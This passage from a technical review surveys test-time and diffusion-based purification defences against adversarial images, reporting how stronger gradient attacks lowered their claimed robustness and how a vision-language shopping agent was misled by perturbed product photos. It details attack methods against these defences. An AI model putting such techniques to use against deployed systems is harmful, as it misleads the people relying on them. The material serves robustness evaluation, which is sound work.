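| SOAP | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| IMF | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
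| Reverse attack | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every defence did worse than its designers reported. Five protected classifiers that were already robust, and none improved on the classifier alone. SODEF, Hedge Defense, AID-purifier and the reverse attack made their classifiers less robust. The anti-adversary layer exactly matched the classifier alone, as expected, since it cannot change the label. The 66.6% figure comes from the RayS test described earlier, and perturbations computed against the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 63.7% with or without the layer.

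Some of the losses are small, and most of these tests used 1,000 pictures, so a single accuracy near 60% has a 95% interval of about 3 points either side. The evidence of harm is strongest for AID-purifier, which lost 5.5 points here and 5.1 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels. SODEF also reduced robustness on a larger classifier, from 66.6% to 64.2%, whereas the originally reported figure with SODEF was 71.3%. Hedge Defense made almost no difference to two other robust classifiers, at 59.2% with and without it on one, and 45.2% against 45.0% on the other. It is safer to conclude that none of the five defences helped than that four of them do harm in general.

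The other four defences protected classifiers that had almost no robustness of their own, and raised their accuracy by 4 to 34 points. The resulting accuracies were still well below the 59% to 67% that several classifiers in the table achieve without optimisation at test time. A defender would do better to use one of those classifiers, which also need far less computing time per picture.

ADP provides the strongest evidence for input-dependence. Under attack, it kept 33.7% accuracy with a classifier that had none by itself, and its accuracy on clean images fell only moderately, to 86.9%. Earlier attacks had reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers behind several fixed transformations to about zero. But ADP also adds random noise and averages over ten runs, and the study did not test noise and averaging without the denoising steps. The 33.7% came from a ten-step attack and is only an upper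 bound on robust accuracy.

### How the attacks worked

The attack on SOAP targeted the label-consistency version, which gave the best CIFAR-10 results. For each image, this purifier tries eleven correction budgets with five steps each and evaluates two altered copies at every step, for a total of 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification.

Croce and colleagues used the averaged gradient described earlier, taken over the pictures u₁ to u_T that the purifier passes through:

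d = (1/T) Σ_t ∇L(f(u_t), y).

The attacker then moves the input along sign(d), runs the purifier again and repeats. After 1,000 iterations, the classifier still labelled only 3.7% of pictures correctly. The purifier's objective probably contributed to this failure. If the classifier labels both altered copies of a cat "dog" with equal confidence, the consistency loss is zero, so the purifier does not correct the error.

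Closed-loop control failed for a different reason. An attacker could succeed without driving the network's internal corrections to zero, which its designers had believed was necessary. Croce and colleagues let the defence compute its corrections, treated them as constants and differentiated through the rest of the network. Their copy of the defence kept 34.5% accuracy against an attack on the undefended classifier. Attacking with this gradient reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

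Attacking ADP did not require gradient approximation. Its designers had replaced the denoising steps with the identity in the backward pass, but those steps are ordinary neural network computations with usable gradients. The new attack used those gradients and averaged them over 200 random draws per step. IMF's single step was also differentiable, and most of IMF's reported robustness came from a classifier with misleading gradients, which had scored 65.4% under a weaker attack and 7.7% under a stronger one.

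On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, AID-purifier raised a classifier's robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. Standard adversarial training achieves more than 40% robust accuracy on the same data, so the improvement may only show that the original classifier was weak.

The reverse attack also depended on an unusual test setup. Its contrastive loss compares each picture with others, and the released code took those from the same batch of attacked pictures. In that setup, the defence raised accuracy from 59.4% to 63.9% against perturbations built on the classifier alone. The improvement disappeared when Croce and colleagues used separate comparison pictures that the attacker could not see or change. Against an attack on the full defence, accuracy was slightly lower than with no defence, even in the original setup. Croce and colleagues had to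 use batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence.

Croce and colleagues call the results disappointing but still consider the approach promising. A defence that optimises at test time can change the input almost freely, and similar methods already help classifiers cope with natural problems such as blur or noise. They also suggest that a slow defence could burden the attacker even more, but this is less convincing. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument, saying that a defence is no more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The defender must also do the extra computation on every picture, while the attacker does it only for the pictures worth attacking.

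### Later defences for CLIP

Researchers have since applied the same ideas to CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP labels a picture with the description whose embedding is closest to the picture's. The survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides defences into those that change the model's parameters during training, those that change them at test time and those that leave them unchanged. The last group appeals to people who use CLIP as released, because fine-tuning it on attacked pictures takes a lot of computation.

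*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC). If φ(x) is the embedding of the input, TTC looks for a change r that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it started:

maximise ‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ 4/255.

If an attacker has moved the picture close to a wrong description, the optimisation should move it away again. But the objective does not determine which direction is right, and it also applies to clean pictures.

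*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports results for TTC and several other defences on CLIP, which alone has 68.1% clean accuracy and 0.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet. TTC raises robust accuracy to 35.8% but lowers clean accuracy to 54.7%. Its robust accuracy is lower on the smaller images of CIFAR-10 (18.4%) and CIFAR-100 (7.0%). The paper's own method reaches 65.9% clean and 60.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and 53.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

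These figures are not evidence of robustness against an informed attacker. In the same comparison, the anti-adversary layer has a reported robust accuracy of 37.1% on ImageNet and 78.5% on CIFAR-10, where CLIP alone has 1.1%. A method that only raises confidence in CLIP's own label should get exactly the same pictures right as CLIP. The improvement must therefore come either from steps large enough to change the label by accident or from a flattened loss surface that misdirected the attack. Neither explanation suggests that the protection would survive an attack designed for the defence, and the other defences' figures may be inflated in the same way.

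Work on CLIP has started to address adaptive attacks. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which proposes a more varied version of the counterattack, acknowledges that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them. *ATAC* (2025) builds such attacks against both its own defence and TTC. The defence alters the image in several ways and measures how its embedding shifts each time. If the shifts point in similar directions, the defence treats the image as attacked and applies a correction.

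One of the paper's own attacks, Lure, deliberately triggers that correction by aligning the shifts, while also maximising the loss of the whole system, averaged over random draws. The attacker can then try to use the correction to move the picture towards a wrong label.

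## Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purifiers also use a generative model to make an attacked picture look natural again. They add random noise to the input and then use a neural network to remove it, instead of searching for the closest natural picture. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the version that most later attacks have targeted.

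### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns from clean pictures with Gaussian noise added. Its network receives a noisy picture and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the squared error of its prediction. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 1,000 steps. DiffPure starts from the input picture instead and uses only the last part of this process:

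1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Add the noise in one go: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
3. Run the pretrained diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. At each step the purifier removes part of the noise that the network predicts, then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

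Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier has to train on attacked pictures.

For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1, which corresponds to the last 100 of 1,000 steps and gives an α of about 0.90. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8 levels.

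Only step 3 is input-dependent, because step 2 adds noise of the same strength to every picture. Some later purifiers also choose the noise level for each picture, which the next section covers.

Too little noise can leave some of the perturbation in the purified image, and too much destroys the content (*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, 2022). When Nie and colleagues raised the noise level t*, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

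The paper supports the method with two theorems. One shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean and attacked pictures, a measure of how different their distributions are, never increases as the noise grows, so the noise gradually reduces the difference. But this doesn't show that the difference is gone at the noise levels in use. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels has an ℓ2 length of about 443 levels, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 43. The noise hides the change to any single pixel, but someone who knew the whole pattern could still detect it easily, so the denoiser has to discard the pattern too.

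The other theorem shows that, with high probability, the distance between the purified picture and the clean one is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. This bound is smallest at t* = 0, which means no purification. It limits the damage that DiffPure does to a picture but doesn't show that DiffPure removes any of the perturbation.

### The original results and the cost of a gradient

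Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 images, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure achieved 70.6% robust accuracy and 89.0% clean accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, achieved at best 65.2% robust accuracy in comparable tests without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy was 40.9% for DiffPure and 37.9% for adversarial training.

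They also reported that DiffPure did better against attacks the defender had not planned for. A classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but only 19.2% under an ℓ2 budget of 1. DiffPure kept 70.0% and 70.9%, respectively.

All these results depend on the attacker's gradient, which takes a lot of memory to compute because every denoising step is a full pass through a large network. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB of memory. At that rate, 100 steps would need about 200 GB.

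Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, whose memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. It starts from the purified image and solves a second equation back towards the noisy one, reconstructing the intermediate images instead of storing them. This gives the exact gradient in theory, but numerical errors build up in practice, so the method may compute gradients at images that the purifier never passed through.

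Segment-wise backpropagation avoids this problem by applying the checkpointing described earlier to the denoising chain. The attacker reruns one short segment of steps at a time, reusing the saved random noise so that each segment produces the same intermediate images as before. Apart from rounding, the gradient is exact for that draw of the noise. The attack is still slow. With 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, attacking one image through a 100-step purifier takes 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion network, plus the recomputation and backward passes.

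### How stronger attacks lowered the figures

Lee and Kim cut this cost with a surrogate process, a shortened copy of the purifier that adds the same total noise but removes it in fewer, larger steps. Their main attack was PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the top-left figure from Nie and colleagues and the rest from Lee and Kim:

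| Attack | Adjoint gradient | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.6% | 63.6% |
| PGD with averaging | 74.4% | 46.8% |

The better gradient lowered accuracy by 7 points under AutoAttack and by nearly 28 under PGD. AutoAttack probably gains less because it stops refining a perturbation once the label changes. Against a random defence, the label may have changed by chance, and the same image may be classified correctly on the next run.

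On ImageNet, the same kind of attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy slightly, from 40.9% to 38.7%. The attack used only 20 PGD steps, so a longer one might have lowered accuracy further.

Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. GDMP, the guided purifier from the 2022 work cited above, had kept 75.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against BPDA, which is weak against diffusion models for the reasons given earlier. The surrogate gradient reduced this to 24.1%. ADP fell from 66.9% to 33.5%, almost exactly what Croce and colleagues had measured. DISCO, a denoiser that does not use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to zero.

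The best noise level also changed with the attack. Under PGD, robust accuracy peaked at about 200 noising steps, twice as many as Nie and colleagues had used. With five denoising steps in both the attack and the defence, Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy of 44.8% at 100 noising steps and 50.4% at 200. The extra noise also lowers clean accuracy, so anyone comparing diffusion purification with a fixed transformation has to choose the noise level under the strong attack and then match the clean accuracy again.

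Lee and Kim also put the purifier in front of adversarially trained classifiers, a combination that Nie and colleagues had found to improve robustness. Under the stronger attack it did the opposite:

| Classifier | No purifier | 100 noising steps | 200 noising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.3% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 69.0% | 58.2% | 53.0% |

This agrees with the earlier re-tests of defences that optimise at test time, none of which improved a classifier that was already robust. Purification raises the accuracy of a non-robust classifier, but here it lowered the accuracy of a robust one by up to 16 points.

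Three later attacks changed what the attacker optimises. DiffAttack (2023) adds a loss on the intermediate pictures to disrupt the purifier's reconstruction. DiffHammer (2024) replaces the average over random draws with a loss based on expectation–maximisation, a statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. DiffBreak (2025) limits LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, instead of the change to each pixel.

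*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares all three on 500 ImageNet-type pictures with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. As in the tests described earlier, each attack ran only through a small diffusion model with three denoising steps. The budget was 4/255, except for DiffBreak, whose LPIPS limit matched the visible difference that the study's own attack produced. These are the resulting accuracies:

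| Attack | Mean filter | JPEG, quality 20 | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 89.4% | 95.2% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 68.6% | 80.6% | 94.0% |
| DiffHammer | 15.4% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| DiffPGD (no averaging over draws) | 13.4% | 32.6% | 51.0% |
| DiffBreak | 31.2% | 36.4% | 47.0% |
| DiffAttack | 7.6% | 21.6% | 40.0% |
| PGD with averaging | 5.8% | 17.8% | 36.4% |

Plain PGD with averaging did at least as well as the specialised attacks, which suggests that a usable gradient and enough draws matter more than an elaborate loss. But none of the attacks ran through the full DiffPure, where a specialised loss may be more useful than on a three-step copy, so the comparison doesn't settle which attack is strongest.

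The table also contains some of the best evidence so far that input-dependence helps. DiffPure lost less clean accuracy than either fixed transformation and kept more accuracy under every attack. In the same study, direct attacks on the mean filter and on a Gaussian filter that adds slight noise fooled the classifier on every picture. Lee and Kim's direct attack on DiffPure, which used the same budget and the same kind of classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, left 38.7% accuracy on ImageNet.

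Neither study tested a fixed transformation that adds as much noise as DiffPure, followed by a classifier trained on noisy images. Such a test would show how much of the advantage comes from the denoiser and how much from the noise.

### Removing the perturbation or confusing the attacker

DiffPure may be robust because it removes the perturbation, as its designers intended, or because its randomness prevents the attacker from finding a perturbation that works. The distinction matters because an attacker can overcome some kinds of randomness by averaging over more draws.

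The original evidence for randomness came from Nie and colleagues themselves. They replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones that use the same diffusion model, and robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They suggested that the deterministic version was easier to attack because it was less random. Lee and Kim later compared random and deterministic denoising under their stronger attack, using five denoising steps:

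| Denoising | AutoAttack, 100 noising steps | PGD, 100 noising steps | PGD, 200 noising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.6% | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| Deterministic | 39.9% | 37.2% | 51.3% |

The gap shrinks from 31 points to 8, and disappears at the higher noise level. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from a weak attack on the random version. Lee and Kim also found that random denoising gains more than deterministic denoising from extra steps, so the gap may be larger for the full purifier. Both versions add random noise at the start, so neither result shows how a purifier without randomness would perform.

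Evidence for removal comes from GDMP. At every denoising step, GDMP pulls the picture back towards the input to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested it with two measures of similarity, mean squared error and SSIM, which compares local structure:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 6.9% |

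Guidance improves clean accuracy, but it also brings back the perturbation because it pulls the output towards the attacked input. All three versions add random noise, so noise alone cannot explain the 38.4%. However, the test does not fully separate the two explanations. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* presents guidance partly as a way to avoid randomness in denoising, so stronger guidance probably also makes the output more predictable.

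When Lee and Kim combined up to 40 purification runs into one prediction, robust accuracy stayed about the same, and at 200 noising steps clean accuracy rose by 8.2 points. A combination of 40 runs varies much less than a single run, so the defence does not seem to depend on the attacker being unable to guess one particular draw. Randomness could still help by making the attacker's gradient noisy, or by smoothing the classifier's decisions over many noisy copies, which is a real form of robustness and the basis of some certified defences.

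The shared-seed attack described earlier is a more direct test of how much a purifier owes to its randomness.

"Removal" may also be too strong a word for what purifiers do. In the sensitivity maps described earlier, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found relatively few places where the purified output stayed the same when the input changed. More often, the output shifted in a consistent direction regardless of how the input had changed. The study concludes from these responses to random noise that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and mostly suppress or redirect the change.

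### NADD and the comparison with adversarial training

In January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proposed NADD, which adds much more noise than DiffPure. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of 16, in a model whose pixel values normally run from −1 to 1, so almost nothing of the picture remains visible. To recover the content, each early denoising step mixes the input back in:

new picture = (1 − w) · (denoised picture) + w · (x + u).

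Here x is the input, w is a weight between 0 and 1, and u is a random offset with an ℓ2 length between 0.75 and 1. This is meant to place the output in a ring around the input, close enough to keep the label but far enough to remove the perturbation. Mixing stops once the noise level falls to 0.585, and the model removes the remaining noise on its own.

One weakness in the argument for the ring is that the ring is centred on the attacked picture. A full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 even on a scale from 0 to 1, so the clean picture lies outside the ring, and staying inside it cannot restore that picture. The final steps without mixing probably provide much of the robustness. When Nguyen and colleagues never stopped the mixing, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation, much as GDMP does.

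It is also unclear why the large initial noise helps. With the published settings for CIFAR-10, w should be above 0.8 at every mixing step, so less than 1% of the original noise would remain after three steps. But Nguyen and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose as they increased the initial noise to 16. They also found that adding fresh noise during denoising made the defence more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but lowered clean accuracy.

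NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so the attacker can backpropagate through all of them without a surrogate. The tests used AutoAttack and PGD, with PGD taking 20 draws per step and running for 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. For each setting, the table compares NADD with the adversarially trained classifier that has the highest worst-case accuracy, which is the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack results. WRN-70-16 is a larger version of the WRN-28-10 network.

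| CIFAR-10 setting | Adversarial training: clean | Robust | NADD: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255, WRN-28-10 | 87.5% | 63.4% | 90.2% | 59.5% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, WRN-70-16 | 92.2% | 66.6% | 90.7% | 60.0% |
| ℓ2 0.5, WRN-28-10 | 91.8% | 78.8% | 93.3% | 81.0% |
| ℓ2 0.5, WRN-70-16 | 95.7% | 82.3% | 93.2% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training leads purification by 4 to 7 points under the ℓ∞ budget. Under the ℓ2 budget the two are about level, since a 2-point lead on 512 images is within the margin of error. Using only one attack would distort the comparison, because adversarial training does better under PGD and purification does better under AutoAttack, as *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) also found.

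On ImageNet, NADD's reported robust accuracy of 44.2% at 4/255 is the highest in the table, and its clean accuracy of 76.2% is more than 12 points above that of the most robust adversarially trained classifier listed. But the comparison may mix attacks. Nguyen and colleagues label the results as AutoAttack, but the accuracies they list for DiffPure (38.7%) and for Lee and Kim's purifier (42.2%) match what Lee and Kim measured with PGD. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored nearly 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a difference in attacks could easily account for its 2-point lead on ImageNet.

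The adversarially trained classifiers in that comparison are also old. The best of them, a ResNet-50 from 2020, has 39.1% robust accuracy. In the *Shared Vulnerabilities* experiments, a direct PGD attack at 4/255 fooled a robust ResNet-50 from the same 2020 work on 32.2% of pictures, but a robust ConvNeXt from 2025 on only 14.2%. The newer classifier has a different architecture, so training alone may not explain the improvement. Still, a defender choosing today would compare NADD with a classifier considerably stronger than the 2020 model.

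NADD's clearest advantage is speed. It takes 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.1 seconds for DiffPure on the same graphics processor and 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's purifier, which runs eight rounds of noising and denoising. Its speed also makes NADD easier to attack thoroughly, so its results should eventually become more reliable than those for slower purifiers.

### Purifiers for text

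Researchers have started to apply diffusion-based purification to text. A text purifier can mask some of the words, or add noise to their embeddings, and then use a diffusion model to reconstruct the text.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026) covers only four diffusion-based defences in this area, three for text classifiers and one for a language model that also accepts images. Attacking such a purifier with gradients is awkward because the attacker has to swap whole words and cannot change them slightly. The attacker can still compute gradients for the vectors that represent the words and use them to choose which words to swap.

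Alotaibi and Ahmed list segment-wise backpropagation through purifiers among the image techniques that researchers could carry over to text. Until researchers try such attacks on a text purifier, its high reported scores are weak evidence of robustness. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 looked better than adversarial training's until Lee and Kim attacked it with a better gradient less than a year later.

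## Setting the purification strength or location separately for each input

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image, which may be too much for some and too little for others. Several newer purifiers estimate how much noise to add, or where to add it, for each image. They allow the most direct test of input-dependence, because an evaluator can replace the estimate with a constant and leave the rest of the purifier unchanged.

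### Estimating a noise level for each picture

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* starts from examples where one noise level does not suit every image. The classifier labelled a dog as a frog after DiffPure's usual 100 noising steps, but labelled it correctly after 60. Another image needed more than 100 steps to remove the perturbation.

The paper's method, SSNI, uses a picture's score to estimate how far the picture is from natural ones. The score is a vector pointing in the direction that would increase the picture's probability fastest, and a pretrained network approximates it. The vector tends to be longer for improbable pictures. On a batch of CIFAR-10 pictures, its length grew steadily as the attack budget rose from 0 to 8/255.

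The score also depends on how much noise the network assumes, so SSNI averages it over noise levels from 0 to 20 steps. If n(x) is the length of this average, the number of noising steps is

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(n(x) − μ)/τ)).

t* is the usual constant level, μ is the mean length over 5,000 clean pictures, and τ sets how sharply the level responds to length. The bias b raises the maximum level. With t* = 100, b = 0 and the published τ of 20, a picture of average length gets 50 steps, one 40 above average gets 88, and one 40 below gets 12. A typical clean picture therefore gets about half the usual noise.

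SSNI's designers added it to three purifiers and attacked them using PGD with 20 draws per step and a surrogate gradient. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Dataset and purifier | Clean: constant | Clean: SSNI | Attacked: constant | Attacked: SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.7% | 93.3% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.5% | 94.1% | 36.7% | 41.0% |
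| CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim | 90.1% | 93.6% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.2% | 70.3% | 30.3% | 33.7% |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 74.2% | 75.1% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet, Lee and Kim | 70.2% | 72.7% | 42.5% | 43.5% |

Clean accuracy rose in every row. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack and two other attacks rose by between 0.2 and 2.4 points. Three of the six gains under attack are about one point or less, which is too small to establish with 512 images.

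These tables include no constant level that matches SSNI's clean accuracy. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, that level would be below 100 steps. Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy under PGD rose between 100 and 200 steps, so the lower level would probably give less than 48% robust accuracy. SSNI may therefore have a real advantage on this dataset, but confirming this would require testing the lower level.

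SSNI is also provably more flexible than a constant level, since it can reproduce any constant level and can give different images different levels. This holds for any estimator, even one that picks levels badly. The added flexibility also gives an informed attacker more settings to target.

### More noise where the classifier looks

In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) present DC, a purifier that adds strong noise to the regions of an image that most influence the classifier and weak noise everywhere else. They argue that perturbations do most harm in the influential regions, so the purifier can alter the rest of the image less.

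To find those regions, DC runs the classifier once and records the activations A₁ to A_C at the end of each block of layers. It combines them into one map per block,

G = (Σ_i |A_i|^p)^(1/p),

enlarges the map to the size of the picture and marks the places where it exceeds a threshold. The mask is the union of the marked places over all blocks. On ImageNet, DC then works as follows:

1. Add noise up to level 0.4 inside the mask and 0.2 outside it.
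2. Between levels 0.4 and 0.2, denoise only the inside. At each step, replace the outside with a copy of the input that has the matching amount of noise.
3. From level 0.2 down to 0, denoise the whole picture.

The second step can fill the mask with texture that matches its surroundings but makes no sense as part of the picture. An earlier remedy repeats every step about 20 times. Pei and colleagues replaced the repeats with a single longer jump, which cut the time for one CIFAR-10 picture from 64 seconds to 7 seconds and the memory from 27.4 GB to 3.4 GB. The lower time and memory use also make it practical to compute gradients for an attack.

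Under PGD with 20 draws per step on ImageNet, they report:

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, level 0.2 | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| DiffPure, level 0.3 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| DiffPure, level 0.4 | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| DC, levels 0.4 and 0.2 | 74.5% | 60.1% |

DC is almost 12 points more robust than the best constant level here, without losing clean accuracy. But DC also averages the classifier's outputs over several runs and uses a different denoising procedure. Lee and Kim found that combining runs can raise clean accuracy by several points. Pei and colleagues did not run DC without the mask, which would have isolated the mask's effect. The attack took only 20 steps, and they do not report an attack that tried to move the mask.

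DC's lead over other purifiers on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. With the smaller of two classifiers, DC kept 80.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, 10 points more than Lee and Kim's purifier. Under PGD it kept 59.4%, less than 3 points more than DiffPure. An adversarially trained classifier in the same comparison kept at least 63.4% under both attacks.

### Adding noise until the embedding settles

DiffCAP is a purifier for vision-language models, which can lose a lot of accuracy when every image gets the same amount of noise. Lin and colleagues report that DiffCAP's designers found DiffPure lowered one model's accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 37.1% to 20.9%. DiffCAP adds noise a little at a time until the embeddings of successive noisy copies are similar enough, typically with a threshold of 0.96, and then runs the denoiser.

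Lin and colleagues give its published accuracy as 80.9% on Caltech-101 (object photographs) and 81.1% on ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) under a PGD-type attack at 4/255. Clean accuracy was 82.6% and 87.2%, respectively. Their own runs came within one percentage point of all four figures.

*MANI-Pure* (2025) criticises DC, SSNI and DiffCAP as "largely fixed or heuristic" and instead distributes noise according to the frequencies that attacks tend to disturb.

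### Replacing the estimates with constants

Lin and colleagues made the comparisons missing from the original papers, using the shopping agent described earlier. The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, and chooses one of five product cards on a web page. The attacker alters the photo on one wrong card, changing each pixel value by up to 64/255, to make the agent pick it. A change this large is visible, but two annotators recognised the products at least as reliably as in clean photos.

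The main attacker does not know the defence. For every page, Lin and colleagues built eight perturbations against the undefended model, five of them smooth and three designed to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. Each page's score comes from the most harmful perturbation. The purifiers work on overlapping tiles so that the page keeps its full resolution. DC here uses four denoising steps instead of its original 200, with about the same accuracy (87.5% against 88.3%).

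The table gives results for 60 attacked pages, with clean cost measured on 200 pages:

| Setting | Clean cost (points) | Robust accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant level 0.048 | 1.5 | 33.3% | 21.7–45.0% |
| Constant level 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% | 38.3–65.0% |
| Constant level 0.175 | 2.5 | 75.0% | 63.3–85.0% |
| Constant level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 75.0–93.3% |
| Constant level 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% | 80.0–95.0% |
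| Constant level 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% | 71.7–91.7% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 43.3–68.3% |
| DC | 3.0 | 87.5% | 79.2–94.2% |
| DC without its mask | 2.75 | 84.2% | 75.0–92.5% |
| DC with the mask over the whole page | 11.5 | 80.8% | 72.5–89.2% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0% | 18.3–41.7% |

SSNI and the constant level of 0.175 reduce accuracy on clean pages by the same amount, but accuracy under attack is 18.3 points higher with the constant level (interval 8.3 to 30.0). On 273 other pages, which the researchers had not used to choose settings, the difference was 17.9 points (12.8 to 23.4).

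Lin and colleagues explain that SSNI's estimate barely changes under attack. On tiles covering the attacked photo, the average estimated level was 0.0785 before the attack, and smooth perturbations raised it by only 0.0008. The score network hardly distinguishes a smooth change of colour or shading from ordinary picture content. SSNI's formula gives a typical clean ImageNet picture about half the usual constant noise level of 0.15, so the attacked photos got roughly the noise intended for clean ones.

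This explanation may be incomplete. The researchers measured the change in level only for the smooth perturbations, but SSNI's accuracy was also 56.7% against the three hardened ones alone. SSNI also cannot set a level above t* + b. Unless the defender sets a larger bias b, even a picture that looks very unnatural gets a level only slightly above 0.15, which is lower than the constant level that outperformed SSNI.

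SSNI did 23.3 points better than a fixed noise level of 0.048, which was its average level on the attacked pages. But tiles with a photo got more noise than that average before any attack. The advantage may therefore come from SSNI applying different noise levels to photos and blank parts of the page, rather than from detecting the attack.

For DC, removing the mask lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points (interval −1.7 to 9.2). On the 273 other pages, the difference was 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0), so any benefit from the mask is probably small. Lin and colleagues conclude that DC's robustness comes from its overall noise level. A constant level of 0.2, which DC uses outside its mask, kept 85.0%, about the same as DC without its mask.

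Another of their experiments suggests why the mask helps so little. Purifying only the product photos reduced clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else reduced it by only 0.8 points. DC preserves clean accuracy by sparing regions that matter less to the decision, but on these pages, purifying those regions loses little accuracy anyway. The attacker changes the same photos that the agent needs to recognise, so the purifier has to apply strong noise to the photos, where it reduces accuracy most.

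DiffCAP did worse than a constant level of 0.1, which reduces clean accuracy by the same amount. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of DiffCAP's stopping rule, with different embeddings and thresholds, and the best kept 35.0%.

These results come from one kind of task and an unusually large budget. In a separate test at 8/255, with questions about text in photographs, SSNI kept 84.7% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for DC and 22.8% for the undefended model. That test did not include a constant strength with the same loss of clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues also checked their versions of SSNI and DC against the published clean accuracies but not the published robust accuracies. They took DC's mask from the vision-language model instead of an image classifier.

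### Why the purifiers still beat JPEG

Although the estimates added nothing when clean performance was matched, the diffusion purifier did far better than simple fixed transformations. Among the fixed settings that reduced clean performance no more than DC did, JPEG at quality 60 did best, keeping 40.0%. Rounding to 3 bits kept 36.7%, and added noise did worse than both. Against the hardened perturbations alone, DC led the best of the three by 45.0 points (30.8 to 55.8). On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the lead was 50.0 points.

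A diffusion purifier is input-dependent even at a constant noise level, so comparing it with fixed transformations is separate from testing whether to set the noise level or location for each input. Lin and colleagues' results favour this kind of input-dependence over the fixed transformations they tested, but give no support for also estimating the noise level or location.

Much of the advantage probably comes from the denoiser, which makes it possible to use more noise. With the usual noise schedule, level 0.2 adds noise with a standard deviation of more than 70 brightness levels. In the test of noise without a denoiser, a standard deviation of only 32 lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points, more than the purifier loses at level 0.2.

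The purifier can be useful without erasing the perturbation. After DC, a median of 91% of a smooth perturbation's energy remained in the attacked photo, by the researchers' measure, yet the agent usually chose the right card. This fits the earlier evidence that purifiers often change a perturbation's effect without restoring the original picture.

### When the attacker knows the purifier

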